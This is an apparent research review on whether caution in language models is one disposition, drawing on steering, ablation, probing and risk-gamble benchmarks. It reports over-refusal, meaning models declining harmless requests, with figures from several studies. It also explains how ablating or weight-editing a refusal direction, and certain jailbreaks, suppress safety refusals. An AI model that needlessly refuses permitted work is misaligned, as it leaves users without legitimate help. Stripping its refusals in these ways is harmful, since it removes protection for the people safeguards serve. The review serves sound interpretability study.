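# Is caution in language models one disposition or many separable ones?

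## What caution covers and how one tests whether it is one thing

Assistants built on large language models decline some requests, weaken claims with words like "possibly", attach probabilities to their answers, recommend the safer of two options, and sometimes predict that things will go badly. People call all of these behaviours caution, but they may come from one mechanism inside the model or from several whose results happen to look alike. A developer who trains a model to stop refusing harmless medical questions would like to know whether the same training will make it more willing to risk a user's money.

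Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into the shares of one company. The model might refuse, saying it cannot give personal investment advice. It might hedge, saying the shares could do well but it is not sure. It might report its uncertainty as a number, such as a 40% chance that the shares will be worth less in a year. It might show risk aversion by recommending a savings account while granting that the shares have the higher expected return. Or it might show pessimism by forecasting the company's collapse when its accounts indicate an average year. One answer could contain several of these behaviors, but each can also appear alone, as when the model forecasts a collapse without hedging.

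### Five behaviours and their measures

A refusal is an answer that declines the request. It is a safety refusal if the model declines because the request is harmful or against policy, and a knowledge refusal if the model lacks the knowledge, for instance because the user named a company that does not exist. Declining a harmless, answerable request is over-refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method takes little compute but is crude, since an answer can apologise and then help. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, had a second model judge each answer instead. They report how often the model declined requests it should decline and how often it declined requests it could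 have answered. Both rates are necessary because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on the first.

Hedging is wording that weakens a claim. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measured its opposite, decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would assign to a claim based only on the answer. They compared this with the model's internal uncertainty, which they measured by sampling 20 more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the original. If five of the 20 do, the model's internal confidence is 0.75, and an answer that states the claim flatly hedges too little. If none do, adding "possibly" to the claim hedges too much.

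Reported uncertainty is a model's stated confidence in its answers. The usual check is calibration, which measures how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Low confidence is cautious only if it is lower than the model's accuracy. If a model states 40% confidence, it is well calibrated when 40% of those answers are right and underconfident when 60% are.

Risk aversion and pessimism are easy to confuse because both can lead a model to advise against an investment. Risk aversion is a preference for a safer option over a gamble with a higher expected value. A model is risk-averse if it chooses a certain $1,000 over a coin flip that pays $2,400 or nothing, since the flip is worth $1,200 on average. Pessimism is expecting bad outcomes more often than the evidence warrants. If 30 of 100 comparable companies lost value last year and nothing sets this one apart, forecasting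 a 50% chance of a loss is pessimistic. To tell which of the two produced a recommendation, a researcher has to ask for the model's forecast separately or state the odds in the question.

### Three hypotheses

On the simplest view, caution is one disposition, something like a single setting in the model that raises or lowers all five behaviours together. Models that refuse more should then also hedge more and take fewer gambles. Turning up the setting within one model should strengthen every cautious behaviour, and no intervention should be able to move one behaviour across its whole range while leaving the others unchanged.

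Caution would be unified in a weaker sense if separate triggers fed a common decision to hold back. The model might have one trigger for danger, perhaps another for unfamiliar names and another for possible losses. Interfering with one trigger should then change one behaviour, while interfering with the shared decision should change them all. Itai and colleagues describe a finding by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) that one model contains a default refusal circuit, which features for familiar entities switch off, so the model declines unless it recognises the name. This circuit would be a shared decision if signs of danger also acted on it, but the finding about names does not establish that they do.

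The remaining possibility is that caution consists of separate dispositions, each with its own trigger and its own decision. If so, an intervention aimed at one behaviour should leave the others unchanged, wherever in the model a researcher applies it. The behaviours could still be correlated across released models, because a company that trains hard for refusals probably trains hard for disclaimers too. Such a correlation therefore cannot rule this hypothesis out.

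Some of these behaviours could well be linked while others are separate. For example, the two kinds of refusal might depend on the same decision while risk aversion does not. Each pair therefore has to be tested, and five behaviours make ten pairs. Researchers have covered these pairs very unevenly, studying refusal heavily, hedging and risk aversion much less, and pessimism hardly at all.

Sharing can also occur at different stages, when the model detects the trigger, when it decides, or when it words the answer. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated detection from decision. They found a signal for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and a signal for refusal in the text that follows it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, suppressed the refusal while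 the harmfulness signal remained. Two behaviours might also share only their phrasing. A model can answer "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" both to a request to build a bomb and to a question about a company it has never encountered. A researcher who measures just before the model produces those words may find a large overlap that is little evidence of why it declined.

### Reading and changing activations

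Researchers look inside a model by studying its activations. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which it revises layer by layer. Qwen3-4B, the small open model that Itai and colleagues mainly studied, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per token. Each list is a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space along which some property varies. Moving along a direction for sentiment, for example, makes the text that the model represents more positive. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) separates the weak claim that some properties correspond roughly to directions from the strong claim that nearly all do. Braun finds abundant evidence for the weak claim and judges the strong one almost certainly false.

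Researchers commonly find a direction by difference in means. They run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the difference by its length gives a unit direction, r. For knowledge refusal, Itai and colleagues paired questions about real things, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, with the same questions about invented ones. Matching the questions matters because any other difference between the two sets, such as topic, length or tone, also ends up in the direction.

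Two operations then test what the direction r does. For activations h at some point in the model, the dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r.

Steering: h′ = h + a r

Ablation: h′ = h − (h·r) r

Steering pushes the activations along r with strength a, or against r if a is negative. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along r. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablating it gives evidence on whether the behaviour needs it. They also count an intervention as successful only if the answer stays coherent, which is sensible because a model that produces gibberish has also stopped refusing. Arditi and colleagues used these tools to find a single direction that governed safety refusal in 13 open models. They also showed that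 removing r from every weight matrix that writes to the activations makes the ablation permanent. The side effects of fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, are harder to foresee because it doesn't start from a known direction as this kind of weight editing does.

Other methods read a model's activations without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the technique's strengths and weaknesses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a large stock of features while using only a few at a time. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used one to look for features shared by several kinds of refusal. Researchers can also intervene on such features by setting some of them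 to zero and feeding the rebuilt activations back into the model.

### How much one direction leaks into another

Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree: 1 means identical, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. For unit directions r and u it is just their dot product, c = r·u. Suppose r is a direction for refusal and u one for hedging. Steering by 16 along r changes the position along u from h·u to

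(h + 16r)·u = h·u + 16c.

So the push leaks into u in proportion to c. Ablation works out differently. Take a signal that consists of u alone. Removing r from it leaves u − c r, and the part of that which still lies along u is

(u − c r)·u = 1 − c².

| Cosine c | Shift along u after steering by 16 along r | Share of a pure u signal left after ablating r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 99.8% |
| 0.19 | 3.04 | 96.4% |
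| 0.75 | 12 | 43.8% |

The middle row uses realistic values. Itai and colleagues report their main results at a strength of 16, and they measured a cosine of 0.19 between their most effective directions for knowledge refusal and safety refusal. At that cosine, nearly a fifth of a steering push lies along the other direction, while ablation removes less than 4% of the other signal. A cross-effect, meaning a change in one cautious behaviour caused by an intervention aimed at another, can therefore appear under steering and nearly vanish under ablation without the two experiments contradicting each other.

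The importance of a shift of 3.04 depends on how much further along u the model places prompts that make it hedge than prompts that do not. The shift would cover most of a 4-unit gap but would be negligible compared with a 60-unit one. A cosine of 0.19 is well above the size typical of two random directions in 2,560 dimensions, which is about 0.02. However, real activations are concentrated in some parts of the space, so one should expect larger cosines by chance.

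Steering along r − c u, which is perpendicular to u, avoids directly changing the activation's component along u. Any remaining change in hedging must then come from how later layers process the steered activation.

### Why the angle does not settle it

Two directions in a model's activations can be perpendicular without being independent. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) constructed a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the one they had found by difference in means. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They proposed a stricter test of independence, which two directions pass only if ablating one leaves the other just as present in the activations at every layer.

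Steering along different directions can also produce the same behaviour. Joad and colleagues derived directions from 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests and incomplete questions, and found that steering along any of them raised refusals in nearly the same way. Braun found a similar pattern in behaviours other than refusal. Seven styles of training prompt gave distinct steering directions for the same behaviours, with much the same overall effect. A low cosine similarity between two directions therefore doesn't rule out a shared decision later in the model's computation.

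Probes have a different weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a probe may succeed by picking up another property that accompanies the target, and that later layers may never use what the probe reads. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise, of no use for the model's task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, for a probe that separates true statements from false ones, the features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Selecting features by both closeness and activity flipped the behaviour nearly three times as often as selecting by closeness alone.

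A probe can also miss activations that affect a model's behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision models that count objects, in which swapping some activations changed the count even though a probe could recover little from them. So if a probe for risk finds nothing in a refusal signal, that does not prove that refusal and risk aversion are separate. Testing whether they are requires intervening on the signal and measuring both behaviours.

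### Double dissociation

The pattern to look for is a double dissociation, a concept from the study of brain injury. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes two patients with reading disorders. One read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. The other read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Either patient alone shows a single dissociation, an impairment of one ability that largely spares another. Together they form a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists have traditionally taken as a sign of separate mechanisms. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method directly to language models by ablating parts of a model and sorting the resulting errors into the categories that clinicians use for language loss after brain damage.

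For caution, a double dissociation means that one intervention changes refusal but not hedging, while another changes hedging but not refusal. One of these results alone does not show that the two are separate, because a single setting could govern both, with hedging more sensitive to it than refusal. A weak intervention on that setting would then remove hedging and leave refusal intact. But if both behaviours fall steadily as the setting falls, lowering it could not remove refusal and leave hedging intact.

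Steering can seem to change one behaviour but not another simply because the second is already at the limit of its scale. The model that Itai and colleagues tested declined every harmful request in their set before any steering, so steering towards refusal could not raise the rate further. On those prompts, safety refusal would seem unaffected whatever the mechanism. A better test would try several steering strengths, in both directions, on prompts where each behaviour can still increase or decrease.

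*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) comes close to showing a double dissociation within refusal. Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT at first refused all the harmful requests and all the prompts about the model itself. Ablating one set of 250 features cut refusals of harmful requests to 55% and left refusals of the self-referring prompts at 100%. Ablating a different set cut refusals of the self-referring prompts to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Ablating random features changed nothing. However, these figures come from matching phrases in the answers. When a second model judged the answers to the self-referring prompts, formal refusals had fallen only from 65% to 40%, and polite deflections made up most of the difference. Gemma disclosed hardly more than before, which means that much of the dissociation for self-referring prompts is a change in wording.

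Some researchers doubt that double dissociations prove much. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism that shows apparent double dissociations as chance extremes of its performance. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network by Plaut (1995) in which damage to one set of connections mainly hurt abstract words and damage to another mainly hurt concrete words, although both kinds of word used both sets. Bullinaria attributes many such results to very small networks or to confounds such as word frequency. The objection from chance is easier to answer for language models, because a researcher can repeat an intervention on an intact copy and compare it with random ablations, which no clinician can do. Plaut's network is a better objection, but it challenges the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules. Two behaviours count as separable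 if a researcher can change each alone, and as entangled if changing one reliably changes the other. A clean double dissociation shows that two behaviours are separable in this sense, whether or not the model contains modules.

If a researcher can disable the trigger for one cautious behaviour without affecting the other, that counts heavily against a single disposition. It doesn't distinguish a shared decision from separate dispositions, because both allow triggers to be disabled one at a time. To tell these apart, a researcher has to look downstream of the triggers for a place where a single intervention changes both behaviours. Finding one is good evidence of a shared decision, but failing to find one is weaker evidence against it, since the search may have missed the right layer or direction.

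## Behaviour: do cautious traits go together in released models?

Researchers can test part of the single-disposition view from behaviour alone. If caution is one disposition, cautious traits should go together across released models, and a model that is cautious in one task should be cautious in others. Researchers have measured refusal and risk-taking on dozens of released models, but seldom both on the same models, and none of the studies below measured pessimism.

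### Gambles with stated odds

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had nine models choose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. They varied the sure amount, repeated each choice 50 times, and estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which the model would pick either option half the time. The risk premium is the gamble's expected value minus the certainty equivalent. For example, a model that is indifferent between a sure $9.50 and a gamble that pays $5 or $15, or $10 on average, gives up 50 cents to avoid the risk, a premium of 5% of the expected value. Since the prompt gives the odds and the expected value, a high premium is unlikely to come from pessimism or bad arithmetic.

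| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |
| Qwen3-8B | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |

At the highest stakes, Opus 5 would accept about $8.5 million instead of a gamble worth $10 million. The two models that stayed near neutral are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Mikaelson and colleagues do not know why only the frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. They suggest that these models may reproduce a human pattern from their training data, or that safety training may make them more cautious when the consequences are larger.

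A model's risk aversion also varied with the task. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 valued a gamble worth 10 tokens of play money at 9.60 when choosing for itself and at 7.76 when choosing for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction. In 13 realistic scenarios, most models stayed close to neutral, while Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. One of these offered an AI system either 14 unsupervised decisions in every 100 or a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 took the 14, although the gamble averaged 45, and explained that human oversight catches its errors. If that explanation is accurate, the choice reflects its view of oversight and is weak evidence of how it would invest money.

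The same benchmark contains a rare comparison of refusal and risk aversion. Opus 5, the most risk-averse of the leading models overall, refused none of its 17,750 prompts, which shows that a model can be averse to gambles without refusing to discuss them. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. Declining to choose is different from choosing the safe option, though the researchers describe the refusals as more extreme risk aversion. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reasons, and they depended heavily on wording. Opus 5.5 refused the scenario about unsupervised decisions 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. An aversion to risk should not depend on the order of the options, so these refusals look more like a reaction to the text.

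Most model families have become less risk-averse over time. GPT-4.1 valued the 10-token gamble at 7.57 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which is as near to neutral as the test could measure. Older models usually calculated the expected value too, but more often let details of the scenario override it. Among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model that behaves the same way across many gambles may therefore only be repeating a calculation. That kind of consistency gives no reason to expect the model to hedge or refuse especially often or especially rarely.

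### Poker

In poker, the prompt doesn't state the odds, so a model has to judge its chances as well as decide how much to risk. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play Texas Hold'em in blocks of 100 hands. They recorded how often each model entered a hand by voluntarily putting in chips before the first shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage. Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered 18% to 23% and raised in 6% to 15%. These differences were larger than the variation between blocks for any one model. They mostly remained when the six models played each other, except that GPT-5.4 played even more boldly and Gemini more timidly.

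So the models have stable styles of play, but these may not reflect attitudes to risk. A model could fold because it is risk-averse, because it overestimates its chance of losing, or because folding is correct. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), another poker test with six models, entering more hands was not enough to earn better returns. The gambles with stated odds also suggest that risk aversion isn't the explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's recent full-size models were all close to risk-neutral in those gambles, yet DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 played poker very differently.

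Caution also varied within the game. Rong and colleagues raised the larger forced bet in steps from 10 chips to 200 while each player still started with 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded by entering fewer hands and raising less. GPT-5.4 mainly cut its raises, and Gemini hardly changed. The researchers instructed every model not to refuse, because a request to play poker might have set off a safety refusal. The results therefore cannot show whether style of play is related to refusal.

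### Declining a question as a gamble

Answering a question is also a gamble if a wrong answer carries a penalty and the model may decline. Researchers can therefore test whether a model weighs risk when it declines a question it may not know the answer to. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave four-option questions to six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. A refusal always scored 0.

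Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect

p − 8(1 − p) = 9p − 8

points from answering. That is positive only when p is above 8/9, or about 89%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models' scores imply that they got about 48% right when they had no option to refuse. At that accuracy an answer loses 3.7 points on average, so they should have refused most questions. Now suppose a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1. A random guess among four options is then worth 8/4 − 3/4 = 1.25 points, and a model should never refuse.

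The models did poorly at both extremes of the scoring. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, they refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. They still refused some questions when a random guess was worth 1.25 points on average, and even when wrong answers lost no points.

Wu and colleagues then kept the payoffs but replaced the question with a pure gamble, such as choosing among four closed boxes. When a right choice earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the models now refused 93% to 99% of the time. The researchers concluded that models can reason about expected value but fail to combine this with answering a question and judging their own confidence. To support this, they split the task into three prompts, one for each skill. With 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one, the six models' average GPQA score rose from −3.47 to −1.31.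 Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, improved in the same way. But refusing every question would have scored 0, so the six models still answered far too often.

The boxes show that these models can weigh a risk, but not that weighing risk is what normally makes them refuse. Overconfidence could explain some of the failure to refuse, because a model that was certain of its answer would expect to lose nothing by giving it, even when a right answer earned no points. But overconfidence cannot explain why models also refuse when wrong answers carry no penalty. Refusing is not the better choice there at any level of confidence, so something other than expected loss must trigger at least some refusals.

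Newer models have much the same problem. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% confident when it is 100, yet the models still answered almost everything. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports refusal rates near zero for 11 frontier models across a similar range of penalties.

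The test by Wang and colleagues also shows that a model can report uncertainty and still not refuse to answer. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 51% but answered most questions. The researchers then applied the correct cut-off to its stated confidence to decide which questions it should answer. This almost eliminated its average loss, so the model had reported enough doubt to justify refusing.

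The way a prompt offers the option to refuse affects how often models refuse. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their probability of being right was above a stated level. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required probability from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did apply the rule when the prompt told them how likely their answer was to be right, but hardly applied it when they had to judge that themselves.

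Rewards for refusing may matter more than penalties for error. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini was wrong on 42% of the questions it chose to answer, and raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 left that error rate about the same. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 points to 40 cut the error rate to 29%. The model still answered some questions, although declining was now worth 40 times as many points as a correct answer. Some evidence suggests that frontier models behave better. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues (2026) in which four frontier models refused more as the required probability rose, although all four still scored worse at the stricter settings than a model that always refused.

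These results suggest that models don't use the same calculation to decide whether to refuse a question as they do to decide whether to take a bet. They are weaker evidence against a shared disposition, because a cautious model might refuse often and gamble little regardless of the payoffs. Testing for a shared disposition would require measuring both refusal rates and risk premiums in the same large set of models.

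### Refusal across model families

Models that decline more questions are not always more accurate on the ones they answer. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false claims by language models, includes answerable factual questions and counts how often a model declines them for lack of knowledge. Llama-3.1-405B, an older model, declined 56.77% of the questions and was wrong in 26.84% of the answers it gave. These figures are linked, since a model that answers only what it is surest of will make fewer errors per answer. But the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B declined 83.09% and still got nearly half of its answers wrong.

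*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines safety refusals in 21 open-weight models. If models differed only in how readily they refuse, those that refused more harmless requests should also have complied with fewer harmful ones. But the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and produced unsafe content for 0.30% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both measures, with 0.80% and 0.16%, and Airavata, an Indian model, did worse on both, with 40.70% and 11.70%. Models evidently differ in how well they recognise harm as well as in how readily they refuse, and differences in recognition could hide a common tendency to hold back.

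Together, these two studies offer some evidence that different kinds of refusal are linked. Llama models over-refused more than Qwen models, whether the apparent problem was danger or a lack of knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B declined only 13.85% of the *HalluLens* questions. But the pattern does not extend to decisions about money, where later models from both families were close to risk-neutral.

It does not extend to every kind of refusal either. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared 30 models on questions designed to elicit social stereotypes. Some questions lacked the information needed to answer, so "unknown" was the right choice. On these, Google's Gemma models leaned towards refusal, while Llama 3.1 came close to neutral answers with fewer refusals. The paper also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor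 into an assistant. This training mainly added refusals and left the models' internal representations largely unchanged. Jeong and colleagues treat only these comparisons within a family as evidence about training, because models from different companies differ in too many other ways.

Hedging is the hardest cautious trait to relate to the others. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how 16 models word their refusals, found no hedging in the refusals it coded. But a refusal usually contains no factual claim to weaken, so this doesn't establish that hedging and refusal are alternatives. The figures also don't show whether models that refuse more hedge more when they do answer.

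Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) related ethics scores to risk appetite across 50 models, but an ethics score is not a refusal rate. Smaller comparisons have little statistical power. With nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Models from one family are also not independent cases, because they share training data and methods. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal habits varied less within families than between them. A correlation between refusal and risk aversion could therefore reflect a company's training priorities rather than a shared mechanism. Conversely, if companies train the triggers for refusal and for risk aversion to different strengths, the two traits could look unrelated across models even if both depend on the same decision process within each model.

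## Steering and ablation of refusal

Steering and ablation can show whether two kinds of refusal depend on the same process inside one model, which comparing released models cannot do. Researchers have applied these methods to refusal more than to any other cautious behaviour. The first results suggested a single mechanism. Later work found several directions for safety refusal, and showed that other kinds of refusal partly persist when researchers remove the safety direction. Yet quite different directions often have much the same effect on whether a model refuses.

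### One direction for safety refusal

Arditi and colleagues found a direction for safety refusal in 13 open models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many difference-in-means directions between harmful and harmless instructions and chose the most effective one. Ablating it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests and hardly changed scores on most general tests of ability. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, a steered Gemma 7B declined to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

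The stated reason for the refusal was danger, so the steering may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous instead of simply making it decline. Arditi and colleagues used "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and acknowledged that it might represent harm or danger. If so, it would be a trigger for safety refusal with no obvious connection to other kinds of caution, whereas a direction for the decision to decline could serve other kinds of refusal as well.

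### More directions, and harm apart from refusal

Taking a difference in means gives one direction for each pair of prompt sets, so it cannot show how many other directions would also work. Wollschläger and colleagues instead used an optimisation procedure that adjusts a direction until it controls refusal. They then looked for whole cones of such directions. A cone consists of every combination

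r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with no λ below zero,

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. The weights cannot be negative because every direction in the cone has to strengthen refusal. To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and measured the effect of ablating each. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. According to their project page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, larger Qwen models supported cones of more dimensions than smaller ones.

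Two directions in a cone can be perpendicular but never opposite. Five dimensions are very few in a space of thousands, so safety refusal still occupies a small part of the activations. Wollschläger and colleagues found that some of the directions passed their strict test of independence, and concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The model seems more likely to add the contributions of these mechanisms together than to use them as backups for one another. If each could produce a refusal alone, the model would still refuse after one was ablated, but ablating single directions from the cones was enough to suppress refusal.

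Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), steered models along two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the models judged the instructions harmful. To test this, the researchers followed each instruction with a question about whether it was harmful, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". A model should answer "Certainly" if it judges the instruction harmful and "No" if it is only inclined to refuse. Without this forced choice, a model steered towards refusal might ignore the question and decline to answer, the researchers said in a discussion of their summary of the work.

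They also found that a model may classify an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. So over-refusal doesn't always come from misclassifying harmless requests as harmful, and improving a model's recognition of harm may not fix it.

Evidence from jailbreaks is mixed. Arditi and colleagues found that a string of text that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing reduces the signal along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests. They note that Zou and colleagues (2023) found little change in a representation of harmfulness under similar attacks, which makes sense if harm and refusal are separate. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two directions as separable, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both. In either case, the model could still have a shared decision to hold back, with danger as only one of its triggers.

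### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues tested whether that decision extends beyond safety, using 11 sets of prompts. Six sets call for refusal on grounds of safety or policy, including requests for help with crime and for professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, with one requesting things it cannot do, such as transcribing a recording, and the other treating it as a person. Two more contain incomplete or indeterminate requests. The last, intended for studying over-refusal, contrasts unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. The researchers computed a direction for each set in each of three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

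Typical cosines between the directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT were 0.4 to 0.6, but the range was wide:

| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Help with crime and hate speech | 0.92 |
| Unsupported and indeterminate requests | 0.80 |
| Harmful and indeterminate requests from the same collection | 0.72 |
| Harmful requests from two different collections | 0.66 |
| General harm and treating the model as a person | 0.23 |
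| General harm and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Over-refusal set and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Sampling noise does not explain the low values, because directions computed from separate samples of the same kind of prompt had average cosines above 0.95. Subject matter does not seem to explain them either. The researchers kept the topics of safety prompts but rewrote them as requests beyond the model's abilities, then computed a new direction. Steering along it raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. However, two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect.

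The source of the prompts may matter more than the kind of request. The direction for harmful requests from one collection was closer to the direction for indeterminate requests from the same collection than to the direction for harmful requests from another. Most of the directions used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison, so they could also reflect differences in style between a collection and that pool. Some of the similarity between kinds of refusal may therefore come from how people wrote the prompts.

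Joad and colleagues also derived a direction for over-refusal by comparing harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. Its cosine with the direction for correct refusals was only about 0.10. The over-refusal direction was less stable than the others, but the result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models can refuse prompts they represent as harmless. At least in these activations, over-refusal does not appear to be a milder form of the response to harmful prompts.

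#### Steering changes the reason more than the rate

The steering test used 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. At the highest strengths, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the first group and 93% of the second. The direction for incomplete requests was less effective in the other two models. It left Qwen-7B roughly unchanged at 50% and 47%, and brought Llama-3-8B to only 65% and 70%. The other ten directions produced high refusal rates in all three models.

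At high steering strengths the model refuses nearly everything, so the directions can differ little in their effects. Moderate strengths are more informative. At one of these, Gemma refused 47% of harmless prompts when steered along the direction for incomplete requests, and all of them when steered along each of three safety directions. The curves had similar shapes, but the safety directions needed less strength, as we would expect if all the directions acted on one control with different efficiency. It is harder to tell whether some directions also separate harmful from harmless prompts better than others, because Gemma was already refusing at least 94% of the harmful ones.

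The model's stated reason for refusing clearly differed between directions. When asked about stealing money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person replied that it was an AI and could not steal. It said it did not understand when steered along the direction for incomplete requests, and called the theft illegal and immoral when steered along a safety direction. Across a larger set of prompts, every refusal by Gemma under the direction for unsupported requests cited its limits, even though the prompts were harmful. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety remained the most common reason under some non-safety directions.

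#### Ablation leaves some refusals behind

With a safety direction ablated, Gemma refused 0% to 15% of requests in the seven sets concerned with safety, policy or over-refusal, but still refused 34% to 45% in the other four. The corresponding rates for Llama and Qwen ranged from 11% to 49%, but these are harder to interpret because the researchers had selected the prompts based on Gemma's refusals.

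Ablating a direction found from safety prompts removed more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals, so safety and non-safety refusals at least partly share a mechanism. The remaining refusals must depend on activations that this direction does not capture. The test cannot show whether ablation reduces over-refusal in Gemma, because Gemma already answered all the harmless prompts used.

A second test showed how much the effect of ablation depends on which direction is removed. Removing any one of the 11 directions from Gemma changed at most 14% of refusals across all the sets. Removing the hate speech direction changed about one refusal in 227, even though the prompts included requests for hate speech and steering along that direction had made the model refuse everything. Joad and colleagues report that removing a direction that combined several kinds of refusal changed 81%. This was their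 best result from several attempts with a more selective mixture of prompts, while simple mixtures averaged 46% or less. The best direction removed 97% of the safety and policy refusals but only 41% of the others. The evidence that Gemma's non-safety refusals have an additional basis is therefore stronger than any estimate of how much they share with safety refusals.

#### Shared features

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into features. For each prompt set, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished correct refusals from correct answers. Any two lists shared at least 731 features, compared with about 61 for two random lists drawn from the 16,384 available. Steering with only ten features per set also raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while random features had much weaker effects. Joad and colleagues describe a shared core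 and a longer tail of specialised features, which shape the wording. These include features for legal disclaimers and for short replies such as "I don't understand".

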